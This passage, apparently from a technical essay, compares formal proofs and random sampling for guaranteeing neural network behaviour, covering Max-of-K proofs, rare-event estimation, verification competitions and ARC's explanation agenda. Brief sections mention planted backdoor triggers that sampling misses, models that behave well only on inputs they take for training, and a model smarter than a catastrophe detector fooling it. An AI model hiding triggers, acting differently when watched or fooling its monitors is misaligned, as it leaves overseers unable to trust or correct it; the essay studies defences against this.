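The cubic proof for Max-of-4 gives an average-case guarantee, because it shows only that the network fails on at most 4.7% of inputs. If all N inputs count equally, a proof that this share is below 1/N would give a worst-case guarantee, because a single failure would make the share at least 1/N.

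If a test has 99% confidence, a network that breaks the claim passes it at most 1% of the time. A network that passes isn't necessarily 99% likely to satisfy the claim, because that probability also depends on how many of the tested networks break it.

### How many tests are enough?

An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far an average of independent measurements can stray from the true average. Suppose a network's true accuracy is s̄, and a tester measures an accuracy of ŝ on n inputs drawn at random from the input distribution. For any margin ε,

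P(|ŝ − s̄| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

The tester chooses the margin and the largest acceptable chance of error, δ. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of one percentage point and 99% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.01, so the number of tests is ln(200)/0.0002, or about 26,500.

The formula doesn't include the number of possible inputs, because the chance that a random test hits a failing input is the share of inputs that fail, whether there are a million inputs or 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. For Max-of-4, 26,500 tests cover 0.16% of the inputs. For texts of 1,000 tokens, they cover practically none but estimate the accuracy just as well. Sampling stops making sense only when the input space is small. Modular addition has 12,769 inputs, so running them all takes less work than 26,500 tests.

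The formula squares the margin of error, so measuring accuracy to within a tenth of a point takes 100 times as many tests as measuring it to within one point, about 2.6 million. The inequality also requires a score with a fixed range, which accuracy has and log-loss doesn't.

A tester needs far fewer tests to get only a lower bound on accuracy, provided the network makes no mistakes on the tests. If the network fails on a fraction p of the inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, making this chance at most δ takes about ln(1/δ)/p tests. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

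### The comparison on Max-of-4

The cubic proof guarantees 95.31% accuracy on average and takes about 2²⁵ operations, or 34 million. Random sampling guarantees the same accuracy with 99% confidence if the model passes all 96 tests, because 0.9531⁹⁶ is just under 0.01. At about 2¹⁶ operations per run, the tests take about 6.3 million operations, less than a fifth of what the proof takes.

This assumes the smaller of the two published estimates for brute force, which is probably closer to the truth. Under the larger estimate, 2⁴⁷ operations, a single run would take 2²³ operations, and the 96 tests would take 24 times as much computation as the proof.

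A network with the average accuracy of 99.92% passes 96 tests without a mistake about 93% of the time. A tester who wants to allow for one mistake needs 139 tests, and has to decide this before starting because adding tests after seeing a mistake would lower the confidence.

| Method | Accuracy supported | Chance of passing a network below that accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic proof | 95.3% | none | 2²⁵ |
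| 96 tests without a mistake | 95.3% | 1 in 100 | 2²³ |
| 432 tests without a mistake | 95.3% | 1 in a billion | 2²⁵ |
| 512 tests without a mistake | 99.1% | 1 in 100 | 2²⁵ |

The small chance of error hardly matters here, because the tester can reduce it to one in a billion with slightly less computation than the proof takes (third row). The proof takes as many operations as 512 runs, so it would have to guarantee more than 99.1% accuracy to beat sampling at 99% confidence (last row).

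Longer inputs make the comparison worse for the proof. With inputs of 20 numbers instead of four, a run takes about five times as many operations, while the cubic proof takes about 25 times as many. Even if the proof still guaranteed 95.3%, it would take about 27 times as much computation as the 96 tests.

The proof is a poor choice for anyone who only wants to know the accuracy of a Max-of-4 network. Filan made a similar point to Gross about GPT-4, saying that we can find out whether it usually does well by checking its answers to some random inputs. He thought proofs would matter if the model behaved very badly on a group of inputs that was hard to find.

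### What the proof adds

A guarantee based on sampling relies on the inputs being drawn honestly. Suppose a company has a Max-of-4 network with 90% accuracy and wants to show a customer 96 correct answers in a row. A random sample of 96 inputs has no mistakes about once in 25,000 attempts. The company can stop each attempt at the first mistake, which comes after about ten runs on average, so it needs about 250,000 runs, or about a second at the speed Gross reported. The customer therefore has to draw the inputs. A proof is valid no matter who wrote it or how many attempts they made.

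A proof also shows where the network is reliable. The cubic proof guarantees a minimum number of correct answers in each of 6,301 groups of inputs. The earlier example group, whose largest number is 50, has 7,500 inputs, and a random sample of 96 would probably include none of them. To support 95.3% accuracy in every group, the tester would need nearly 400,000 runs, even after running the smallest groups in full, which would take over 700 times as much computation as the proof.

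Because the proof works through groups, the same strategy can also support other claims. Gross told Filan that it can show that at most a certain number of inputs fail, or weight some inputs much more heavily, though the bounds may be much worse.

The groups matter most when an adversary chooses the inputs. The average Max-of-4 network fails on about 13,000 inputs, so an adversary who tries random inputs finds a failure after about 1,250 attempts and can then reuse it. Neither the proof's 95.3% average nor a sample of 96 inputs with no failures prevents this. But the cubic proof also lists which smaller numbers passed its checks, and the network is right on every input made up of those numbers. An operator could check each incoming input against this list and refuse the 4.7% that the proof doesn't cover. The sample guarantees the right answer only on the 96 inputs tested.

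### Failures too rare for a sample

By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion at 95% confidence takes 3 billion tests with no failures. For a network with 100 billion weights, this is about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. A proof as long as a billion passes through the weights would take a third as many operations, so even a very long proof can beat sampling when failures have to be this rare, though nobody has such a proof.

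Failures this rare still matter for heavily used models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that language models receive billions of queries a day. At two billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a billion means about two failures daily.

Random sampling is almost certain to miss a trigger that someone has planted in a network. One extra neuron is enough to make a network with 1,000 input bits fail on a single input of the attacker's choice, and the chance that a billion random tests include that input is about 10⁻²⁹². Ruling out the trigger requires a worst-case guarantee, because even an average-case proof that limited the failure rate to one in a billion would allow about 10²⁹² failing inputs.

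### Estimating rare failures

Some methods between ordinary sampling and proof estimate a small probability without waiting for the event to happen. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) set up the standard test for these methods. It used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. The rare event was that the model ranked one particular token highest as the next token.

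The researchers ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text to find the true probabilities. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

One type of method, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution that makes a rare event common, then corrects for the change. If an input is a million times more likely under the new distribution, each time it causes the event counts as a millionth of an occurrence. The other type extrapolates from the network's internal values. It splits the values from each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion artificial sets of values. This assumes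 that the two parts vary independently, which may be false.

Wu and Hilton compared two types of method for estimating the probability of a rare model output, importance sampling and activation extrapolation. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, which is sometimes infeasible. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but it is easy to estimate how likely that hash is by treating the outputs as random.

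The test was also narrow. Wu and Hilton drew each token of the text independently and looked at only one output token, although the harms people worry about usually require long outputs or a series of actions.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test and questioned its scoring. Wu and Hilton's score is undefined when a method reports zero, so they adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without the adjustment, the importance sampling methods often reported exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The extrapolation method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

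Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, a probability of one in a billion is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten. The method starts with a collection of internal states and scores each by how close it comes to producing the target token. At each step it discards the states that score below a threshold, copies the others, changes the copies slightly and raises the threshold.

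These estimates are less biased than extrapolation's but vary more. Extrapolation scores better if underestimating a danger is much worse than overestimating it. Parulekar and Liu also draw their states from a distribution fitted to the network's internal values, and their method can greatly underestimate the probability where that fit is poor.

Other recent work keeps the query fixed and studies the randomness in a model's answers. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

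An automated judge classified the answers as harmful or harmless. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, most requests would have at least one false alarm among 10,000 answers. But the same judge flagged at least one answer from another model, Olmo-3-7B, for only 17.9% of the requests, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of the 74%.

The team also used importance sampling, drawing answers from a version of the model that they had pushed toward harmful behavior by changing its internal values. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce about the same estimates. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

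*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and devotes more of its sampling to partly written answers that look likely to lead to the rare event. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts how the risk grows with the number of queries, based on how often a smaller set of queries leads to the behavior. The forecast's accuracy depends on how closely those queries match later ones.

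ARC has since met its goal of beating random sampling for one kind of network. The method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights to approximate how the values in each layer are distributed, without running any inputs. The team tested it on networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer. With about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with less than 30% error. Those probabilities are 100 times too small for that many runs to measure. The estimates come without a guarantee, and the advantage can disappear in deeper networks of the same width. The team considers trained networks, and networks designed by an adversary, to be open problems.

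None of these methods can exclude a planted trigger. Importance sampling would have to find the trigger, and extrapolation assumes that rare inputs resemble common ones, an assumption an attacker can make false. Wu and Hilton suggest that the methods might help with a related danger, a model that behaves well only on inputs it classifies as coming from training. Testers could define a range of inputs broad enough to include any the model might receive in use, then estimate the probability of a catastrophe over that range. This would need methods that stay accurate at far smaller probabilities than those in Wu and Hilton's experiments.

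### Proofs about the neighborhood of one input

Researchers routinely prove worst-case guarantees, but usually only for inputs close to a given one. A local robustness certificate is a proof that the network gives the same answer for every input within a certain distance of the original. For example, a 28 × 28 grayscale image has 784 brightness values. If each can change by up to two steps in either direction, there are about 5⁷⁸⁴, or 10⁵⁴⁸, variants, and the certificate covers them all.

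A verifier does this by computing with ranges of values. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the claim is that the output never exceeds 1 for x between −1 and 1. Each ReLU returns at most 1, so their sum is at most 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. The verifier then splits the range at 0. When x is positive, the second ReLU returns 0 and the total is at most 1. When x is negative, the first returns 0 and the total is again at most 1, which completes the proof. Current verifiers get tighter ranges by using sloping lines instead of constant limits, and like Reluplex, they split only where they have to.

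An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares these programs. Each problem consists of a network, a time limit and a property to prove, specified for example by one image and the size of the changes allowed. A program earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The time limits in a set of problems add up to at most six hours, or 3.6 minutes each for 100 images. Running the network on an image takes a tiny fraction of that time.

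*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven programs that finished the contest, which had 25 sets of problems. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, came first, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again against a field of 13 programs, with a newcomer called Vibecheck second and PyRAT third. The problems included the collision-avoidance networks from the Reluplex work and much larger image classifiers.

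The ranking doesn't show how many problems the programs can solve. The best program on each set gets 100 points even if it solved only a few of the problems in it.

Rounding affects these proofs, as it does those for Max-of-4. To allow for this, earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the required conditions by a small tolerance, so one program's proof of a property and another's counterexample to it could both count as correct. In 2026 the organizers began requiring a counterexample to meet the conditions exactly before it can overturn another program's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results in borderline cases can still depend on how a computer runs the network.

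Unlike a claim about accuracy on all inputs, a local certificate covers only one neighborhood and shows only that the answer stays the same there, not that it is right. For some tasks the answer should change, as in Max-of-4, where replacing a 49 with a 51 can change which number is the largest. A network that ignored small changes would be wrong on such inputs.

Testers can combine local certificates with random sampling. If a verifier certifies the neighborhood of each of 299 randomly chosen images, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the verifier would succeed on at least 99% of images from the same source. Each certificate covers every input in its neighborhood, but the conclusion about other images is statistical. At 3.6 minutes per image, certifying all 299 takes up to 18 hours.

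For networks or inputs too large for its usual method, the verifier NNV can use conformal prediction, which runs the network on a sample of inputs and uses the results to predict a range that will contain most future outputs. Kaulen and colleagues note that this scales better than NNV's exact methods but gives only a probabilistic guarantee, even within the neighborhood of a single input.

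## Over which inputs does the guarantee hold?

The theorem s̄ ≥ b concerns an average over the input distribution D, so a proof requires a mathematical definition of D. A tester, by contrast, can draw inputs from a chatbot's live traffic without being able to describe that traffic. The theorem also needs a label l for every input, so somebody has to define the right answers.

Max-of-K has an exactly defined input distribution and correct output, but natural text doesn't. Nobody has a formula for the probability that a user will send a particular message, and most messages have many acceptable replies. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work on rare catastrophes, Hilton assumes that somebody supplies an input distribution, a model and a specification of the catastrophe. For a deployed language model, only the second of these exists in a form a proof could use.

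### Four ways to define the text

The table compares four definitions for the earlier example of a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and room for 1,000 of them.

| Inputs | N | What the checker reads besides the model | Where the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token sequence | 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ | nothing | on average over sequences that are nearly all gibberish |
| Independent random tokens | up to 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ | the token probabilities for each position | for random strings of that kind |
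| A fixed dataset | the number of items | every item | for those items |
| Text from a generative model | up to 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ | the generator's weights | for that generator's text |

A theorem about every token sequence requires no knowledge of language. If the accuracy bound were 100%, it would hold for anything users might send. Any bound short of 100% is nearly worthless, because a model could fail on every plausible text and still have an average accuracy that rounds to 100%. If a writer has about ten plausible choices for each token, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ plausible texts, or one in 10³⁶⁹⁹ of all sequences.

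In their tests of rare outputs, Wu and Hilton drew each token independently, with a separate list of probabilities for each position. Their distribution of English words produces strings like "is invent School not found from". Another distribution produces strings that open with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continue with fragments in capital letters.

A formula like this can shorten a proof. Suppose a score adds up one contribution from each of 40 random hexadecimal characters. Its average is the sum of the 40 contributions' averages, so the checker adds 40 × 16 = 640 products instead of going through about 10⁴⁸ possible strings. This shortcut doesn't work through a nonlinear layer, and neither did the tables for Max-of-4. Users don't write random strings, so an operator would learn little about deployment from even a tight bound.

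A fixed dataset is easy to specify, because the list of items is the definition. The proof doesn't need an account of how the text was written, but the checker has to read the whole dataset, and in the crosscoder proof it also has to read an encoding of the dataset in features. The theorem then covers only the items in the dataset. Extending it to new messages takes a statistical argument that they resemble the old ones. That argument is weaker if the dataset is the model's own training data, because training adjusted the weights to fit those particular items.

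The fourth possibility is the output of a generative model, which ARC mentions in *Low probability estimation in language models* as an example of a formally specified distribution. The generator turns random numbers into text, so D is the distribution of its output on random numbers. A proof has to cover the generator and the model together as one larger network. Reading the generator's weights may only double the reading. But a generator that writes 1,000 tokens one at a time runs 1,000 times, with each run depending on the ones before, so worst-case assumptions would compound over far more steps. How closely the generated text resembles real messages also remains an empirical question.

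### Moving a proof to a new distribution

The Max-of-4 proofs split the inputs into groups, bound the accuracy on each group and combine the bounds. If w is a group's share of the inputs and b is its bound, the overall guarantee is the sum of w × b over all groups. Gross and colleagues keep the code that bounds a group separate from the much simpler code that combines the groups, so only the combining code has to change for a new input distribution.

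| Group | Bound | Original weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Overall guarantee | | 0.981 | 0.77 |

Updating the guarantee takes three multiplications and no runs of the network. But group B's bound of 0.9 means the network is right on at least nine-tenths of the group as weighted by the original distribution. If the new inputs in group B come mainly from the remaining tenth, the 0.9 no longer applies, and without more information the guarantee drops to 0.5. A checker can avoid this by splitting the group into inputs the proof covers completely and inputs it doesn't cover. The cubic proof for Max-of-4 allows this split because it lists which smaller numbers passed.

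Under the original weights, even a perfect bound on group C would add only one point, so the proof's author has little reason to work on that group. Under the new weights, a perfect bound would add 20. Gross and colleagues warn that bounds may be poor on a distribution far from uniform, because the proof may not devote enough computation to the inputs that matter under that distribution.

The bound can also be lower on the new inputs because the network really is weaker on them. For example, only 2,401 Max-of-4 inputs, or 0.014% of the total, consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6, and a typical training run included about 55 of them. The OV table often fails to favor the right answer for numbers this small, so an application that used only small numbers could get many wrong answers even though the network's average accuracy is 99.92%.

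In other cases the network answers correctly, but the proof is too coarse to show it. Under the uniform distribution, the sub-cubic proof loses only about seven points by rejecting inputs that have a number too close to the largest. In an application where the two largest numbers always differ by one, the same rule would reject every input whose required gap is two or more, including many that the network answers correctly. The proof's author would need to go back to testing those numbers individually.

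Sometimes an operator knows only roughly how the inputs will change. Gross and colleagues can still bound accuracy on any distribution over the valid sequences, because their groups together cover all of them. With no information about the distribution, the bound is that of the worst group, which is 0 in the example. Limits on each group's share of the inputs are enough to improve it. If group B receives at most 30% of the inputs and group C at most 5%, accuracy is guaranteed to be at least 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.92, again provided that B's own bound still holds.

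A bound on average performance also carries over to a new input distribution if no input becomes much more common. The cubic proof limits failures to 4.69% of uniformly drawn inputs. If an application gives no input more than five times its uniform weight, its failure rate can't exceed 5 × 4.69%, or about 23%. At 22 times the uniform weight, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. For a language model, moving from all token sequences to only the plausible ones multiplies the weight of each plausible text by about 10³⁶⁹⁹, so only a bound that was already essentially perfect would still be useful.

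An operator could also estimate the weights by sorting a sample of messages from live traffic into groups. The bound for each group would still be proven, but the estimated weights would have a small chance of error. This method requires groups that a program can recognize, and nobody has found such groups for a language model.

### Infinitely many inputs

Many networks take measurements as inputs, and a measurement can be any real number in a range. Gross and colleagues point out that running every input can still work, even though there are infinitely many. The main condition is that the input space is compact, which means roughly that finitely many neighborhoods cover it, however small we make them. A program must also be able to compute the input distribution and the score to any desired precision.

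Suppose the input is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the score never changes by more than ten times the change in the input. A checker can divide the range into 1,000 equal intervals and run the network at the middle of each. Every input is within 0.0005 of one of these points, so its score is within 0.005 of a score the checker has computed. The average of the 1,000 scores is therefore within 0.005 of the true average. Accuracy is harder to bound because it can jump between 0 and 1 where two answers tie, so the checker has to count any interval that might contain a tie as wrong.

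The same idea works for some infinite sequences. If a program reads an endless stream of bits and always answers eventually, there is a single limit on how far it reads in any stream. If it never reads past the 20th bit, running it on the roughly one million possible 20-bit openings gives its answer for every stream. The set of all finite texts isn't compact in this sense, but a checker can set a maximum length that covers nearly all of the weight and count longer texts as wrong.

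The number of input dimensions is therefore a bigger obstacle than the infinite number of possible inputs. A grid with 1,000 points for one input number has 10³⁰ points for ten.

### Does a proof have to explain the data?

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah wrote in 2015 that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on". *You Are What You Eat* (2025) quotes him to argue that alignment requires understanding how data shapes a network. If he is right, a compact proof about a language model also has to describe the text the model works on.

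Suppose a very simple model predicts each token from the one before it, using a table of probabilities. Its total loss on a training text depends only on how often each pair of tokens occurs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs. The checker can read 2 trillion tokens once, count the pairs, and combine the counts with the table. The proof uses the number of times "Obama" follows "Barack", which is most of the time, but it doesn't have to explain why the two words go together.

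Real language models use much more of the preceding text. There are 125 trillion possible triples of tokens, far more than the text contains, so a table of triples would be mostly empty and would hardly summarize it. A compact proof needs a shorter description of regularities in the text, namely which contexts the model treats alike and how often they occur.

Correlations in the data can greatly change a bound. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that requires three conditions at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. If they always occur together, it is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. Whether they occur together can depend on the inputs as well as the model. Without information about the correlation, a proof can't give a bound below 10⁻⁶.

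David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, thinks this problem could sink ARC's project. ARC looks for heuristic explanations rather than proofs, but both have to take some facts about the data as given. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) gives the example of GPT-2 following "Barack" with "Obama". An explanation of the network can't include the history that made Obama famous, so it has to include the pairing as an "empirical regularity", an unexplained fact about the training data.

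Matolcsi worries about where explanation should stop. If researchers may accept some facts without explanation, they could also accept "the model behaves nicely whenever the prompt asks it to", which would explain nothing about the behavior they care about. Explaining too much is also a problem. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. An automated search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the network that could hide deception. ARC hoped to design a scoring rule that would direct the search to the right facts, but Matolcsi doubted that such a rule exists.

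In 2024, ARC proposed scoring an explanation by how surprising it is plus how surprising the behavior remains once we have the explanation, both measured in bits. Lower totals are better, so a lookup table of memorized facts is acceptable if no other explanation has a lower total. The score lets us compare explanations but doesn't give us a method for finding them.

ARC's position has since changed. In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC replied to Matolcsi's post that ARC had once expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as a queen being worth nine pawns. It now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone. The rules of chess and the two programs playing determine how much one program's chances fall when it loses its queen, so an explanation should predict it. Only facts about data from an unknown source may remain unexplained, and ARC prefers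 the simplest facts that suffice.

By that standard, "Obama" following "Barack" qualifies because it is simple, but "this model always behaves nicely" does not, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. According to the reply, sampling from a distribution with the second fact built in would mean drawing a text at random and drawing again if the model misbehaves on it.

A proof of a network's accuracy is informative only if D, the set of inputs it covers, is defined independently of how the network performs on them. If D contained only the inputs that a Max-of-4 network answers correctly, the theorem that the network has 100% accuracy on D would be true but useless.

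The reply makes the boundary clearer, but ARC hasn't shown that it can separate facts about the data from facts about the network in practice. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, lists separating "learning about the environment" from "testing computational machinery" among ARC's most ambitious goals. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving these goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. ARC plans to explain networks in purely computational settings first, so its approach to real data remains untested.

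Using a generative model as the data source doesn't avoid the problem. A generator that writes realistic messages has learned regularities from real text, and the proof now has to deal with them in the generator's weights. In the comments, Matolcsi worried that a search for explanations would waste much of its effort on the generator. Another commenter argued that if explaining a network takes little compute compared with training it, explaining the generator should be feasible too. That is reasonable if the premise holds, but nobody has yet explained a network of that size. Matolcsi answered that a formal distribution only postpones the problem, because somebody eventually has to train a model on real data and explain how it behaves.

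Models that use tools are also harder to cover because some of their inputs depend on their own actions. If a model runs code, it then reads the interpreter's output. A proof could include the interpreter, which is itself a program. If the model searches the web or talks to people, D has to account for how websites and people respond. In its reply, ARC proposes representing such facts with a learned model of the environment, so any resulting guarantee would depend on that model's accuracy.

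### Defining the right answer

For next-token prediction, the dataset supplies the labels, because the right answer is whatever token came next. This is a complete formal specification, but it rewards imitation, so a model that repeats a common mistake in the text scores better than one that corrects it.

The choice of performance measure also affects which proofs still work. Gross and colleagues expect to extend their cubic proof from accuracy to log-loss with little effort, because it already computes the gap between the right answer's logit and each wrong answer's. The sub-cubic proof needs more work, because it would have to bound the loss on the inputs it now counts as wrong.

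Narrow properties of a model's output are easier to specify than what makes an answer good. For example, Wu and Hilton asked whether a model ranks one particular token highest, and a developer could define "the output never contains this password" exactly, whatever the input.

For broader harms, ARC considers using another AI system as the specification. The "catastrophe detector" in *Competing with sampling* could be several copies of GPT-5 that investigate whether an output looks suspicious. It returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Because the detector is a program, the claim "the detector returns 1 on at most one in a billion inputs from D" is formal if D is formally defined.

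A proof of that claim would still bound only the rate at which the detector flags catastrophes. The true rate is at most that rate plus the rate of catastrophes the detector misses, and ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. Matolcsi describes a version that tries to reduce the misses by giving a weaker but trusted model a very long time to examine each action. Such a detector would be too slow to check every action in use, which makes a proof more attractive, but the proof would also have to account for the detector's long computation.

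ARC would also search for bad inputs instead of trying to predict what users will send. One program adjusts the input distribution D to make catastrophes as likely as possible, while training adjusts the model to make them rare. The guarantee then depends less on any single definition of the inputs, but it still covers only the distributions the search can find.

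## Does the saving grow or shrink as models get larger?

Developers can make a transformer larger by letting it read longer inputs, expanding its vocabulary, widening its layers or adding more of them. Each change lengthens the brute-force proof and a compact proof by different factors, and each can loosen the compact proof's bound.

### Longer inputs

The saving grows fastest with input length. After studying Max-of-4, Gross and colleagues reused their proof strategies on networks that read 5, 10 or 20 numbers, and on networks that read 10 numbers, each with 128 possible values instead of 64. The table gives their estimates, averaged over 151 networks of each kind.

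| Numbers per input | Possible values | Possible inputs | Brute force | Cubic proof | Cubic guarantee | Sub-cubic guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 64 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 64 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 64 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% | 56.1% |
| 10 | 128 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2⁹⁶ | 2³¹ | 88.2% | 62.2% |

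The brute-force counts may be about a hundred times too high, as the count for Max-of-4 probably is. This hardly matters for 20 numbers, because brute force would be infeasible even if each input took a single operation. The cubic proof took under two minutes.

The guarantee fell by about seven points as inputs grew from 4 to 20 numbers, while the networks' true accuracy, which the team estimated by sampling, fell by less than half a point. So nearly all of the drop comes from the proof. Part of the reason is probably that the cubic proof counts an input as correct only if every smaller number in it passed its check. If 1% of the smaller numbers fail, an input with three of them passes 97% of the time, but an input with nineteen passes only 83%.

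The sub-cubic proof lost more, about 14 points. The mean+diff trick also helped less for 20 numbers, where it added only 7.5 points, than for 4, where it doubled the guarantee.

These results can't be extended to inputs as long as those language models read, because the task becomes nearly trivial. With 4 numbers, about 6% of inputs contain a 63, the highest possible value. With 20 numbers, 27% do. With 1,000 numbers, nearly every input does, and a network that always answered 63 would almost always be right.

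The enormous saving also depends on the claim covering every possible sequence. For a claim about a fixed collection of texts, longer texts increase the compute per run but not the number of runs.

### A larger vocabulary

With 10 numbers per input, doubling the number of possible values from 64 to 128 gives 1,024 times as many inputs but makes the cubic proof 8 times as long. The proof's length grows with v³k², where v is the number of possible values and k is the length of the input. The published counts are five to ten times that product.

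For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of 1,000 tokens, v³k² is about 10²⁰. A machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about a day and a half, or up to two weeks with the extra factor of ten. This is feasible, but the estimate is for a one-layer network with no MLP layer. The step that replaces mixed sequences with pure ones also suits only tasks like Max-of-K, in which the network must retrieve one item from its input.

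Even for that network, whether 10²⁰ operations is a saving depends on the claim. Suppose the network's internal lists have 4,096 values, which gives it about 480 million weights. For a claim about all 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts, the proof is far shorter than running the network on every one, which is infeasible. But under the usual recipe of 20 tokens per weight, the network would be trained on only about 10 billion tokens. For a claim about just that text, running the network on all of it takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the cubic proof would take at least 25 times as many.

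The proof also gets longer relative to the network. The cubic proof takes as many operations as 4,000 passes through the weights for Max-of-4, and about 260 billion passes for the larger network. The sub-cubic proof grows with v², so it would need only about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations. But its guarantee had already fallen to 62% with 128 values and 10 numbers, and nobody has tested it with a vocabulary anywhere near 50,000.

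A checker could shrink the vocabulary by grouping tokens that the network treats alike into one case. Gross suggested to Filan that two capitalizations of the same word are a good candidate, because the network almost always handles them the same way. In Max-of-K, every number needs its own case, because the network receives each one as a separate symbol, with no indication in the input that 50 and 51 are neighbors. If a language model's 50,000 tokens fell into 5,000 groups, the cubic proof would be 1,000 times shorter.

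Language models may not treat similar words alike enough for a proof to group them usefully. Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym and found that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, changed its prediction of the next token 21% of the time. Some of those changes may be right, since synonyms are rarely interchangeable in every sentence. But a proof that puts two synonyms in the same case has to allow for the difference, which loosens the bound.

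### Wider layers

Width barely affects the number of operations in the Max-of-K proofs, since doubling it roughly doubles the operations in the matrix products and doesn't change the number of cases. It can hurt the bound more. For a matrix product with random signs, the worst case is √d times the typical value at width d, or 8 times at width 64 and 64 times at width 4,096.

Greater width makes worst-case assumptions looser, but it improves estimates that don't need to be proved. The more terms a network adds up, the more predictable their total is. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its method beats sampling on wide random networks.

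Some researchers hope that width will help proofs too, because wide networks seem to contain a lot of redundancy. A language model can keep most of its abilities when engineers store its weights in four bits each, delete rows and columns from its matrices, or drop whole layers. If a wide network computes nearly the same function as a narrow one, a checker might be able to work with the narrow one instead. Several recent theorems show that such narrow networks exist, under conditions that matter here.

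The strongest result is by Wang, Wang and Ziyin (2026), in *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks*. For example, their method can compress a layer of 1,000 neurons whose input depends on a single number x. Near x = 0, each neuron contributes roughly a constant plus a multiple of x, so the total has roughly that form too. Two of the neurons, with new output weights, can reproduce the total's constant and its multiple of x. The remaining error comes from x² and higher powers, and a third neuron can remove the x² part.

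With m input numbers, matching all terms up to the power k takes at most (m + k choose k) neurons, however many the original layer had. Each additional power shrinks the error by a constant factor. The resulting error bound holds for every input in a bounded region, as a proof requires.

In their experiments, the method worked well on networks with two input numbers. In networks with random weights, it cut each of four hidden layers from 1,024 neurons to 66, and the output changed by about as much as rounding error on inputs in the unit disk. The team also trained five networks to imitate a smooth function of two numbers. The compressed versions typically came within 5% of the original network's error with 304 times fewer weights.

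The trained networks violated one of the theorem's conditions in every trial, because the region of inputs was too large for the size of the weights. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about them. The evidence that compression worked comes from a test on 150,000 points, followed by a search for points where it worked less well.

The theorem also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and inputs with few dimensions. Matching terms up to the fifth power takes at most 3,003 neurons per layer for inputs with 10 dimensions, about 3.5 million for 50, and about 8 trillion for 1,000, which is far more than any network has. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary image datasets seem to vary in only 10 to 50 dimensions, but they haven't extended the theorem to inputs that only approximately have that few dimensions.

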